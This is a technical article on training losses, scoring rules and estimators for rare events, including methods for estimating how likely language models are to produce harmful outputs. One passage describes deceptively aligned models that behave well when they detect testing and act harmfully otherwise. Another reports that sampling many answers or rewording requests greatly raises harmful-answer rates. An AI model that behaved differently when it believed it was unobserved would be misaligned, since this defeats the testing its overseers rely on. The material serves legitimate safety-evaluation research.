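Cross-entropy multiplies the error on each outcome by that outcome's true probability, so errors on rare outcomes add little to it. Developers can train on a different loss, change the mix of training data, or judge finished models by a different score. Several of these changes give rare events more weight, but each has a drawback, and none can show how often an event happens if the data contain no examples of it.

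### Other divergences

In the three-outcome example, model Q gives the rare outcome a tenth of its true probability of 0.001, and model Q′ is off by five percentage points on the common outcome. The table gives each model's distance from P by several measures.

| Measure | Q | Q′ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.0009 | 0.0500 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.0007 | 0.0123 |
| KL divergence | 0.0014 | 0.0110 |
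| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 0.0081 | 0.0195 |
| Rényi divergence, order 3 | 0.0464 | 0.0262 |
| Rényi divergence, infinite order | 2.303 | 0.057 |

Only the Rényi divergences of order 3 and above rank Q′ ahead of Q. Total variation distance and the reverse divergence put even less weight on the rare outcome, relative to the common one, than cross-entropy does.

Total variation distance also has a weaker slope. If an event has a true probability of one in a million and the model gives it one in a billion, cross-entropy pushes the event's logit upwards with an average strength of about 10⁻⁶, compared with at most 10⁻⁹ for total variation distance. The slope of total variation distance is proportional to the model's own probability, so the correction gets weaker the further the model underestimates the event.

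In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) chose total variation distance because it lets a model ignore some of its data. Training sets contain garbled sentences and wrong summaries, and cross-entropy forces a model to give all of them some probability. The researchers argue that the model then also spreads probability over corrupted text that nobody writes.

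Computing the total variation distance requires P, so Ji and colleagues first replaced P at each position with a distribution that puts all its probability on the token x that occurred. The distance from Q is then 1 − Q(x), and its average over the data is an upper bound on the true distance. But minimising 1 − Q(x) is the same as maximising the linear score, which is not proper and favours giving the most common token a probability of 1. Ji and colleagues' final loss, called TaiLr, therefore mixes this distance with cross-entropy. It multiplies the surprise of each token by a weight:

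Q(x) / [γ + (1 − γ) · Q(x)]

Training treats the weight as a constant when it computes the slope. At γ = 0 the weight is always 1, which gives ordinary cross-entropy, and at γ = 1 the slope is that of 1 − Q(x). In between, the slope is the same as that of

−ln[γ + (1 − γ) · Q(x)] / (1 − γ)

This expression stays finite when Q(x) is zero, so the model can give a token zero probability without incurring an infinite loss. With γ = 0.01, the best model for the three-outcome example is (0.909, 0.091, 0). A token tends to lose all its probability if its true probability in a given context is well below γ. Ji and colleagues got their best results with a γ of about 0.00001 for writing stories and about 0.1 for translation. They also set a minimum weight to stabilize early training, which lets tokens that would otherwise fall to zero keep a fraction of their true probability.

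They tested TaiLr with LeBrun and colleagues' method, using a small network trained on image captions as P and training new models on 10,000 of its sentences. Text generated by the TaiLr model had a perplexity of 26.9 under P, compared with 31.6 for the model trained on cross-entropy. On held-out sentences from P, the two models had almost the same perplexity, 22.4 and 22.6. When the researchers corrupted real sentences step by step, the cross-entropy model overestimated the probability of the corrupted sentences, increasingly so as they got longer, while the TaiLr model's error stayed nearly constant. These gains suit text generation, where a lower probability for odd outputs is usually welcome, but in a system that forecasts accidents, the same loss would tend to remove the events of interest.

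Losses based on higher-order Rényi divergences have the opposite problem. The order-2 divergence depends on the average of P(x)/Q(x), which also requires P. If every training text is unique, each has an observed frequency of 1/n, and substituting this for P(x) gives the average of 1/(n · Q(x)). A text whose surprise is 10 nats higher than another's then counts about 22,000 times as much. In a real corpus, the most surprising texts include corrupted files and random strings, so a few of these could account for almost all of the loss.

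### Changing the mix of the data

A developer can keep cross-entropy but give rare events more weight in training. If the developer multiplies the loss on each outcome x by a weight w(x), or makes x appear w(x) times as often in the training data, the best model's probabilities are proportional to w(x) · P(x) instead of P(x).

Suppose a certain pump failure has a probability of one in a million, and a developer raises its share of the training data to 1 per cent. The average push on its logit becomes up to 10,000 times as strong, so the model learns much faster which sensor readings precede the failure. But it now treats the failure as a 1 per cent event. To correct its forecasts, the developer must multiply the odds of failure by the true odds divided by the training odds:

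(0.000001 / 0.999999) / (0.01 / 0.99) = 0.000099

If the model gives a failure probability of 50 per cent after a reading, the corrected probability is about one in 10,100. If it gives 99 per cent, the corrected probability is about 1 per cent. The correction assumes that failures and normal days look the same in the new mix as in the old one. It also requires the true failure rate, which the rebalanced data no longer contain. If the developer's estimate of that rate is ten times too high, the corrected probabilities for rare failures will also be about ten times too high.

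Copying a rare example does not add variety to the data. A log of a million days contains one such failure on average, and it would take about 10,100 copies of that failure to make up 1 per cent of the data. If it happened on a Tuesday, the model might learn that pumps fail on Tuesdays. A log of a billion days contains about 1,000 different failures, and the developer can keep all of them and discard most of the normal days.

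A developer could also copy the failures and divide the loss on each copy by the number of copies. This restores the correct failure rate at the minimum of the loss, but it also restores the original average slope, so most of the gain in speed disappears.

Tests of automated vehicles use a related method. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles per road death, so by the rule of three a vehicle would need about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is at least as safe. In a 2024 paper, Liu and Feng used the term "curse of rarity" for the problem that dangerous events are so infrequent that most driving data contain little information about them. Feng and colleagues reported in 2023 that simulated traffic could speed up such tests by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They trained the surrounding cars to create dangerous situations at critical moments,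 and weighted each crash by how likely those manoeuvres are in ordinary traffic. The weights come from recorded human driving, so if people cut in front of other cars twice as often as they do in the records, the estimated crash rate will be wrong however many crashes the simulation produces.

### Focal loss

Focal loss changes the weights automatically. Its authors introduced it in 2017 for detecting objects in images, where most regions contain only background. The loss on an outcome x is

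−(1 − Q(x))^c · ln Q(x)

where c is a setting, often 2. At c = 0, this is cross-entropy. At c = 2, an example to which the model already gives a probability of 0.99 has its loss multiplied by 0.0001, while one with a probability of 0.1 keeps 81 per cent of its loss. Training therefore concentrates on the examples that the model finds hard.

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that a model trained perfectly with focal loss still identifies the most likely class. They also proved that focal loss is not strictly proper when its focusing parameter c is above 0, so the model's probabilities are generally wrong even with unlimited data.

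For a rare event the error can be enormous. Suppose there are two outcomes, the rare one has probability p, and the model gives it a small probability u. Under cross-entropy, the common outcome has a loss of about u and the rare one a loss of −ln u, so the average is about

u − p · ln u

which is lowest at u = p. With c = 2, the loss on the common outcome is multiplied by u² and becomes about u³, while the loss on the rare one hardly changes. The average is then

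u³ − p · ln u

Setting the slope of the expected focal loss to zero gives u³ = p/3, where p is the rare event's true probability and u is the model's estimate. For p = 10⁻⁶, u is about 0.007, which is about 7,000 times too high. Under cross-entropy, the penalty for overestimating the rare event keeps the estimate down, and focal loss removes most of that penalty.

The distortion follows a known formula, so it can be undone. Charoenphakdee and colleagues derive a transformation that recovers the true probabilities from a perfectly trained model without changing the order of the classes. In their experiments, it made probability estimates more accurate. In the example, the transformation is roughly p = 3u³, so if the model's u is 10 per cent too high, the corrected p is about 33 per cent too high.

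Other researchers had found that image classifiers trained with focal loss gave reliable confidence levels even without a correction. Charoenphakdee and colleagues attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. Deep networks tend to be overconfident, while a classifier that minimizes focal loss is underconfident whenever its top class has a probability above one half. This cancellation applies to the most likely class and does not ensure that the model gives an accurate probability for a one-in-a-million event.

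### Scores that emphasise the tail

Evaluating a model only on the extreme events that occurred rewards exaggeration. Suppose an engineer compares two forecasters only on the days when a pump failed for good, which is one day in 1,000. The honest forecaster, who gives a failure probability of 0.001 every day, has a surprise of 6.9 nats on each of those days. A forecaster who declares failure certain every day has a surprise of zero and so scores better. Lerch and colleagues named this the forecaster's dilemma in 2017 and noted that public discussion of forecasts usually focuses on extreme events.

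Scoring only the failures distorts the forecast for the same reason oversampling does. It gives failures a weight of 1 and all other days a weight of 0, so the best-scoring forecast gives failure all the probability. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) note in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.

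Two established scores avoid this while still concentrating on the tail. The censored likelihood score, which Diks and colleagues proposed in 2011, merges all outcomes outside the tail into one. If the outcome lies in the tail, the penalty is −ln Q(x). Otherwise, it is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to outcomes outside the tail. A forecaster who exaggerates the tail's probability is therefore penalized whenever the outcome falls outside the tail. If only the rare outcome counts as the tail in the three-outcome example, Q's expected penalty is 0.0014 nats above the minimum, and Q′ attains the minimum. This reverses the cross-entropy ranking, because the error of Q′ on the common outcome no longer matters. But the penalty for the tenfold error is no larger than before.

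The threshold-weighted CRPS is a version of the continuous ranked probability score for numerical outcomes such as temperature. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome y is at most x, the penalty is

∫ w(x) · [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx

where 1(y ≤ x) equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The weight depends on the threshold x rather than on the outcome y, which keeps the score proper. With a weight of 1 above 40 degrees and 0 below, a forecaster who always predicts extreme heat pays for it on every mild day.

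With this weighting, nothing below 40 degrees affects the score, so a forecast with absurd probabilities for mild weather can still get the best possible score. Combining the tail score with the ordinary CRPS fixes this, and Ólafsdóttir and colleagues cite a study in which one such combination worked best. They also recommend that the user of the forecasts choose the weight, because a forecaster could choose one that favours their own forecasts.

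The CRPS also weights places unequally when scores are averaged over many of them. If extreme rainfall is ten times as heavy in one town as in another, the same relative forecast error counts ten times as much in the first town. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues object that each town has built its drains for its own rainfall, so accuracy matters equally in both. Their scaled version of the tail score removes this effect for extremes. The logarithmic score doesn't have this problem, but it requires the forecast's probability density, which is not always available.

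### Properties that no score can identify

Even a well-chosen tail score cannot identify how heavy a tail is in the limit. Extreme value theory measures this with the extreme value index, which is 1/β for a tail that falls like x^(−β). Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, ask whether a score could give forecasters an incentive to report this index honestly. The score's expected value would have to be lowest only when the forecaster reports the true index. Statisticians call a property elicitable if it has such a score, as the mean does with squared error.

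Brehmer and Strokorb prove that the extreme value index is not elicitable, using a mixture of two distributions. Suppose one distribution has a tail of x^(−4) and the other a tail of x^(−2), so their indices are 1/4 and 1/2. Draw from the second with probability λ and from the first otherwise. The probability of exceeding x is then

(1 − λ) · x^(−4) + λ · x^(−2)

For any λ above zero, the second term dominates once x is large enough, so the index of the mixture is 1/2. If λ is one in a million, this happens only beyond x = 1,000.

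Now suppose a suitable score exists. Reporting 1/4 must then have a lower expected penalty than reporting 1/2 at λ = 0, and a higher one at λ = 1. The expected penalty under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected penalties under its parts, so the difference between the two reports' penalties is linear in λ and must be zero at some λ between 0 and 1. The index at that λ is 1/2, so reporting 1/2 should have a strictly lower expected penalty, but the two penalties are equal, which contradicts the assumption that a suitable score exists.

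Some properties that are not elicitable by themselves can be computed from others that are. The variance, for example, follows from the mean and the mean square. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite number of elicitable properties is enough to determine the extreme value index.

Asking forecasters for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem either. If the true tail is x^(−4) and the forecast is the mixture with λ = 10⁻⁶, the forecast gives every outcome at least 0.999999 times its true probability density, so its cross-entropy is at most a millionth of a nat above the minimum. If the two are swapped, the excess is at most 0.31 millionths of a nat, yet the lighter-tailed forecast understates the chance of exceeding 10,000 by a factor of about 100. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that under every proper score, the expected penalty can be arbitrarily close to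 the minimum while the index is badly wrong. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any set of proper scores applied together.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reply that this is a limit of the data rather than of scores. In a sample of 10,000 draws from the mixture, there is a 99 per cent chance that none comes from the heavy-tailed part, so no method could detect it. They add that the same construction works for the variance, yet nobody concludes that scores are useless for ordinary forecasts. They are right about the second result, but the first holds for any sample size, provided mixtures are allowed. The data cannot rule out the mixture, but an engineer can do so by assuming that the tail is a single power law from some point onwards, and can then estimate β by maximum likelihood from the data beyond that point.

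### Properties that scores can identify

The probability of one fixed event A does have a suitable score, because it is the average of a quantity that is 1 when A occurs and 0 otherwise. Both Brier's score and the logarithmic score have their unique minimum at the true value. The difficulty is the number of samples. Suppose a model gives A a tenth of its true probability p. The average difference in logarithmic score between the model and the truth is about 1.4p, and its standard deviation for a single item is about 2.3√p. For the average to be twice its standard error, a test set needs about

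(2 × 2.3 / 1.4)² / p = 11/p

items, or 11 million for a one-in-a-million event. With Brier's score, the same calculation gives about 20/p. In both cases, the evidence comes from a small number of occurrences of A, roughly 11 or 20. Multiplying the score by a large constant doesn't help, because it increases the noise by the same factor.

Quantiles at a fixed level are also elicitable. To find the temperature that only one day in 1,000 exceeds, a scorer can penalize a forecast by 0.001 for each degree it is above the outcome and 0.999 for each degree it is below. Raising the forecast slightly then lowers the expected penalty only if the outcome exceeds the forecast on more than one day in 1,000.

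Banks and insurers often need to know the expected shortfall, which is the average loss when losses exceed a high quantile. According to Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, the expected shortfall generally has no suitable score by itself, but it does have one jointly with the quantile. They prove similar results for other summaries of the losses beyond a quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that this may keep scores useful in practice, because most users want a high quantile or an expected shortfall and need the extreme value index only to extrapolate to them.

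### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly instead of looking for a single score. Their method has two parts, one for how often extremes occur and one for how severe they are.

The check for occurrence is the number of times the outcome exceeded a high threshold, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities that it would. Suppose the probabilities of more than 100 millimetres of rain in 100,000 daily forecasts add up to 20, and 30 days are that wet. The ratio is 1.5, so the forecasts appear to understate the chance of heavy rain. If the forecasts were right, 30 or more such days would still occur about 2 per cent of the time. The neural weather models in Wessel and colleagues' test did well on a ratio of this kind.

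The severity check uses only the days on which the rain exceeded 100 millimetres. For each of these days, it uses only the part of the forecast above that threshold to compute the probability that the forecast gave to an amount no larger than the one observed. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If many are above 0.9, the forecast tails are too light. A forecast is tail calibrated if it passes both checks in the limit of ever higher thresholds.

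Each check can miss errors that the other detects. A forecaster who halves every probability above the threshold passes the severity check, because the proportions within the tail are unchanged. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who passes the occurrence check but fails the severity check. Each day's rainfall follows an exponential distribution whose mean varies at random from day to day. The forecaster also states an exponential distribution, but draws its mean independently from the same distribution of means, and so knows nothing about the particular day. The average forecast probability is correct at every threshold. But extreme rain usually falls on days with an unusually high mean, when the forecaster's tail is far too light.

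Ordinary calibration does not imply tail calibration, so the checks add information to standard tests. They still need extremes in the data. With 30 exceedances, the ratio has a standard error of about 18 per cent, and the checks cannot be used for thresholds that no outcome has exceeded. The definition also requires numerical outcomes, so to use it for text, researchers would first need a numerical rating of each output, such as its degree of harm.

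### Choosing among checkpoints

During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and usually keep the one with the lowest held-out cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues found that this rule can select a checkpoint with poor coverage. Measuring coverage directly requires knowing P, so they propose a tournament that compares the checkpoints with each other.

A candidate checkpoint's score against a rival is the share of held-out items to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the candidate does. The candidate's result is its highest score against any rival, and the candidate with the lowest result wins. Suppose Q and Q′ from the three-outcome example are the only candidates, N is 5, and ten of the 10,000 held-out items are the rare outcome. Q′ gives the rare outcome ten times as much probability as Q does, so Q has a result of 0.1 per cent. Q never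 gives any outcome more than 1.06 times as much probability as Q′ does, so Q′ has a result of zero and wins, whereas cross-entropy would usually select Q.

A bad rival could distort the tournament by giving certain texts far too much probability. But a rival's probabilities add up to at most 1, so the texts to which it gives at least M times their true probability make up at most 1/M of real data. Chen and colleagues use this fact to prove that the winner's coverage at a large ratio is close to the best candidate's coverage at a smaller one. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, 100,000 held-out texts and N = 1,000,000. Apart from constant factors, the share of data that the winner underestimates by a factor of a billion or more is at most the sum of three terms: the share that the best candidate underestimates by a factor of 1,000 or more, 0.1 per cent for bad rivals, and 0.006 per cent for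 the limited sample. This bound holds even if no model in the family matches P. A second version of the tournament removes the term for bad rivals, but it requires text generated by the models and a candidate reasonably close to P on every possible text.

In Chen and colleagues' graph experiment, the checkpoints that the tournament selected gave better results with many attempts per problem than the checkpoint with the lowest divergence. The method takes little compute for a small number of checkpoints, because it needs only the probabilities they assign to held-out data. But it can detect a checkpoint's error only if another checkpoint does better. If every checkpoint gives a rare event a thousandth of its true probability, no ratio between their probabilities is large, and the tournament misses the error.

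### When the event is missing from the data

Suppose a log of a million days contains no permanent pump failure. For a model that only estimates how often failures happen, a failure probability of zero minimizes every strictly proper loss on this log, and focal loss too. Oversampling or weighting failures doesn't help, because there are no failures to copy or weight. Even with tail scores, a forecast that wrongly rules out extremes gets the best score on a sample that contains none.

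A neural network can still give the failure a sensible probability by generalising from related faults, and the loss may influence how well it does so. Landsgesell and colleagues suggest tuning the choice of training score, like the learning rate. But tuning compares results on held-out data, and if those data contain no failures either, it can't show which loss led to the most accurate failure probability.

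The missing information then has to come from elsewhere. If the manufacturer's records show that one pump in 10,000 fails permanently each year, a developer can add a term to the loss that penalises the model when its average failure probability departs from that rate. This corrects the average but doesn't help the model predict when a pump will fail, because it still has no examples of what the sensors record before a failure. Simulated failures could provide those examples if the simulation reproduces the physics accurately. The developer would then train on data in which failures are far more common than in reality, and use the manufacturer's rate to correct the predicted odds.

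## How can the chance of a rare harmful output be estimated if not from the loss?

Researchers can estimate Q(A), the probability that a model produces an output in A, without further data from P. They can run the model as many times as their computing budget allows and, if they have its parameters, examine how it computes each output. Forecasting a rare event in the world, such as a pump failure, is harder because it requires data about the world. An estimate of Q(A) does not correct errors in Q about the world.

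For a chatbot, Q(A) also depends on what users type. Some studies fix one request and estimate how often a randomly sampled answer is harmful. Others choose a distribution of inputs and estimate how often an input drawn from it leads to the output in question.

### Why tail risk matters

The main example in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, is an AI system that suggests actions for engineering projects and must never suggest one that causes large-scale harm. Training for good average performance can fail to control the probability of such an action. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause harmful outputs and developers train the model on whatever the team finds. If harmful inputs are rare enough, the team finds none, and the developers still don't know how much risk remains.

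The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* argues that estimating this chance is useful partly because a model may process far more inputs in use than in training. If each query has a one in ten million chance of producing a harmful output, a billion queries would produce about 100 harmful outputs, but a test of a million queries would have a 90 per cent chance of finding none.

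Inputs can also change after release. If an odd phrase that triggers harmful answers appears in one request in ten million, a billion requests lead to 100 harmful answers. If the phrase then spreads online until it appears in one request in 1,000, the same number of requests leads to a million harmful answers.

The centre considers deceptive alignment a particularly dangerous case. A deceptively aligned model has harmful aims but behaves well whenever it detects training or testing. Even a very capable one would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally, though perhaps too rarely for testers to notice. The centre argues that a rough estimate of the chance of a catastrophic action would be enough to distinguish such a model from a harmless one. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a harmless model would almost never produce one by accident, while a deceptive model would do so on purpose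 each time it mistook a test for real use.

### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest method is to generate n outputs and count how many fall in A. Write q for Q(A). The count has a mean of nq and a standard deviation of about √(nq), so the relative error of the estimate is about

√(nq) / (nq) = 1/√(nq)

As with training data, estimating q to within about 10 per cent takes about 100 occurrences. If q is one in a billion, that requires 10¹¹ outputs, or 50 trillion tokens at 500 tokens per output, and a person or a program must check every output for harm.

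Plain sampling can still reveal more than the usual safety test, which generates only one or a few answers per request. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open chatbots. For each request, they generated one answer by taking the most probable token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers. A judge model rated every answer for harm. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

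| Chatbot | Single answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's errors may account for part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, 63 per cent of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the chatbot never wrote anything harmful. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than that. If its false-alarm rate was the same for every request and chatbot, the rate was at most about one in 50,000, which could explain a figure of 18 per cent but not one of 74 per cent.

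### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from another distribution R, called the proposal, under which A is common, and then corrects for the change. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by R(x):

Q(A) = Σ Q(x) = Σ R(x) · [Q(x)/R(x)]

Both sums run over the outputs x in A. The right-hand side is an average over draws from R, so with n draws x₁, …, xₙ the estimate is

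(1/n) · Σ [Q(xᵢ)/R(xᵢ)] · 1(xᵢ in A)

where 1(xᵢ in A) equals 1 if xᵢ is in A and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if R gives positive probability to every output in A that the model can produce. The method suits language models because they supply Q(x) for any given text.

Suppose A consists of two harmful answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in a million. The proposal produces each of them a quarter of the time. A draw of the first answer counts as 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 millionths, a draw of the second as 0.8 millionths, and any other draw as zero. The average is 0.25 × 3.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1 millionth, which is Q(A). About 170 draws from the proposal are enough to estimate Q(A) to within about 10 per cent, whereas sampling from the model itself would take 100 million draws.

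The ideal proposal is the model's own distribution restricted to A:

R*(x) = Q(x)/Q(A) for x in A, and zero otherwise

Every draw from R* has the same weight, Q(A), so a single draw gives Q(A) exactly. But R* cannot be used in practice, because its formula contains the unknown Q(A), and sampling from it would require generating only harmful answers, in exact proportion to their probabilities under Q.

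A bad proposal can give an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. Suppose R produces the second answer half the time but the first only once in 10,000 draws. A sample of 1,000 draws then has a 90 per cent chance of missing the first answer. If it misses, the estimate is about 0.2 millionths, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent error of 3 per cent.

### Fitting the proposal with cross-entropy

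Researchers usually choose the proposal from a family of distributions that are easy to sample. The cross-entropy method picks the member R that minimises KL(R*||R). Chatterjee and Diaconis showed in 2018 that, under fairly general conditions, importance sampling needs roughly e^KL(R*||R) draws. In plain sampling, R equals Q and the divergence is ln(1/Q(A)), so the formula gives 1/Q(A) draws, which is about how many it takes to see A once.

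As in training, minimising this divergence is the same as minimising a cross-entropy. Apart from a constant factor, the quantity to minimise is

−Σ Q(x) · ln R(x)

where the sum includes only outputs in A. Researchers estimate it with draws from a first, rough proposal R₀ and weight each harmful draw by Q(x)/R₀(x). Unlike in ordinary training, harmful outputs contribute all of this loss, however rare they are.

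Angell and colleagues use this method to estimate the probability of harmful answers. Their proposals are altered copies of the chatbot, whose internal activations they shift to make harmful answers more common. Using a tenth of the requests, they choose the strength of the shift, the number of tokens the altered copy writes before the original model takes over, and the share of the original model's probabilities to mix in at each token. They then use these settings for all requests.

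The handover to the original model keeps the weights from becoming extremely large. The weight of a text is the product of the ratios Q/R for its tokens. If each ratio is 1.1, the weight of a 500-token answer is about 5 × 10²⁰, and a few such answers would dominate the estimate. If the original model takes over after 20 tokens, all later ratios are 1 and the weight is about 6.7.

With 1,000 draws per request, importance sampling gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. It also did at least as well as plain sampling on two less dangerous faults, flattery and invented facts, with a larger advantage on flattery, the rarer of the two.

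The evidence is weakest for the rarest answers. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000, more than a third of reference sets of 10,000 plain samples contain none. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference set contained no harmful answer, which makes the remaining reference values too high on average. Some of their estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, are far too small to check by sampling.

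Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another chatbot reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19 per cent for the most harmful rewording. In plain sampling, the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers after fewer attempts. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the model's behaviour when many people ask for the same thing in their own words.

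Other methods search for rare texts without using an altered copy of the model. According to Angell and colleagues, Dorman and colleagues (2026) use a random walk over whole texts that favours those a judge rates highly. The experiments by Dorman and colleagues measured the readability of stories from a small model trained on children's stories, so they do not show how well the method would estimate the risk of harmful answers.

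### Tests against known probabilities

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduces a benchmark for checking much smaller probabilities. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards, and they always chose the most probable next token, so only the input was random. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. The event A was that the model chose a particular target token.

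To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. In nearly every case, they then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times per target, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

They tested two forms of importance sampling. One draws each input token independently but favours tokens that tend to raise the target's logit. The other is a random walk that changes one input token at a time and favours inputs with a high target logit. The random walk can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

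Wu and Hilton also tested activation extrapolation, which needs no example of the event. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the model's activations or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the target token. The simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

A more elaborate version, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the activations just before the logits into two uncorrelated parts. It combines the first part from every run with the second part from every run, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the target token requires an unusual value of both parts, and each unusual value occurs once in 10,000 runs. The sample would contain about 6.6 of each on average, which make about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations, or one in 100 million. This is the correct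 probability if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates by the Itakura–Saito loss,

r − ln r − 1

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so before scoring they transformed each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of the other target tokens. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The best constant estimate stands in for plain sampling.

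| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both forms of importance sampling beat activation extrapolation on average, but none of the methods is accurate. The best loss for the four-layer model, 1.48, is what a method would get by overestimating every probability by a factor of 11. Wu and Hilton believe that the random walk does better on larger models because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition improved with many more samples but levelled off at a worse loss than importance sampling, so part of its error comes from assuming independence rather than from using too few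 samples.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find examples of the event. Their example is SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. No feasible search can find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate the chance of that output as zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

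Activation extrapolation could also lead to new ways of training a model to lower its estimated probability of harm. With importance sampling, such training amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find harmful inputs and train the model on them. Training the model to lower an estimate based on activations could also reduce risks for which nobody has found an example.

### Multilevel splitting

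Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones. It needs a score that rises as an output gets closer to A. If L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are levels of the score s and s ≥ L_K means that A has occurred, then

Q(A) = Q(s ≥ L₁) · Q(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · Q(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

The procedure starts with a sample of N ordinary cases and sets the first level so that, say, the top tenth of them exceed it. It discards the rest and replaces them with copies of that top tenth. It then moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level, until the copies are a varied sample of the cases above it. It sets the next level so that a tenth of this new sample exceeds it, and repeats these steps until the level reaches A.

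An event with a probability of one in a billion needs nine such levels, since 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. If the copies at each level were independent, the relative variance of the estimate would be about 9 × (0.9/0.1)/N = 81/N. An accuracy of 10 per cent would then need 8,100 cases per level, or about 73,000 in all, compared with 10¹¹ for plain sampling. The random steps between levels require additional computation.

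Small steps are difficult in text because changing one token can change the whole meaning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore applies splitting to activations near the end of the network. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. The random steps must follow the distribution of activations that real inputs produce, which the paper approximates with the heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution. In the paper's tuning runs, using a normal distribution instead typically raised the loss about fivefold.

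This approximation is the method's main weakness. Some serious underestimates, most visibly on random hexadecimal text, came from a poor fit in the tail rather than from too few random steps. The method can also count activations that no real input produces. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a certificate of safety.

### A score for estimates of zero

Parulekar and Liu object to the way Wu and Hilton avoid infinite losses. Fitting a correction requires the true probabilities of many rare events, which developers would not have in practice. They propose a different score, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability q and an estimate u, it is

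∫ (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = u

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when u is zero. The slope with respect to u is (u − q) · (u + ε)^(−α). It is negative when u is below q and positive when u is above it, so the loss is lowest when the estimate is correct. With ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss and α = 0 gives half the squared error.

To average over events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by q^(α−2), so that the same relative error gets about the same penalty for every event. They can also give the rarest events extra weight. The setting α determines how heavily underestimating a probability is penalized relative to overestimating it by the same factor. At α = 1.5, the penalty for a tenfold error is about 2.96 in either direction. At α = 2, it is 6.7 if the estimate is too low and 1.4 if it is too high.

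Parulekar and Liu compared the methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark without the fitted correction, and the ranking depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition for the two-layer model. At α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat splitting. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, but the loss at α = 2 penalises overestimates lightly. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, a problem that Wu and Hilton's correction had made less severe.

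A developer worried about missing a real danger may prefer the method that overestimates, while one with few people to investigate alarms may prefer splitting. But developers can also add a safety margin to an estimate, so overestimating is a weaker advantage than accurately ranking failures by likelihood.

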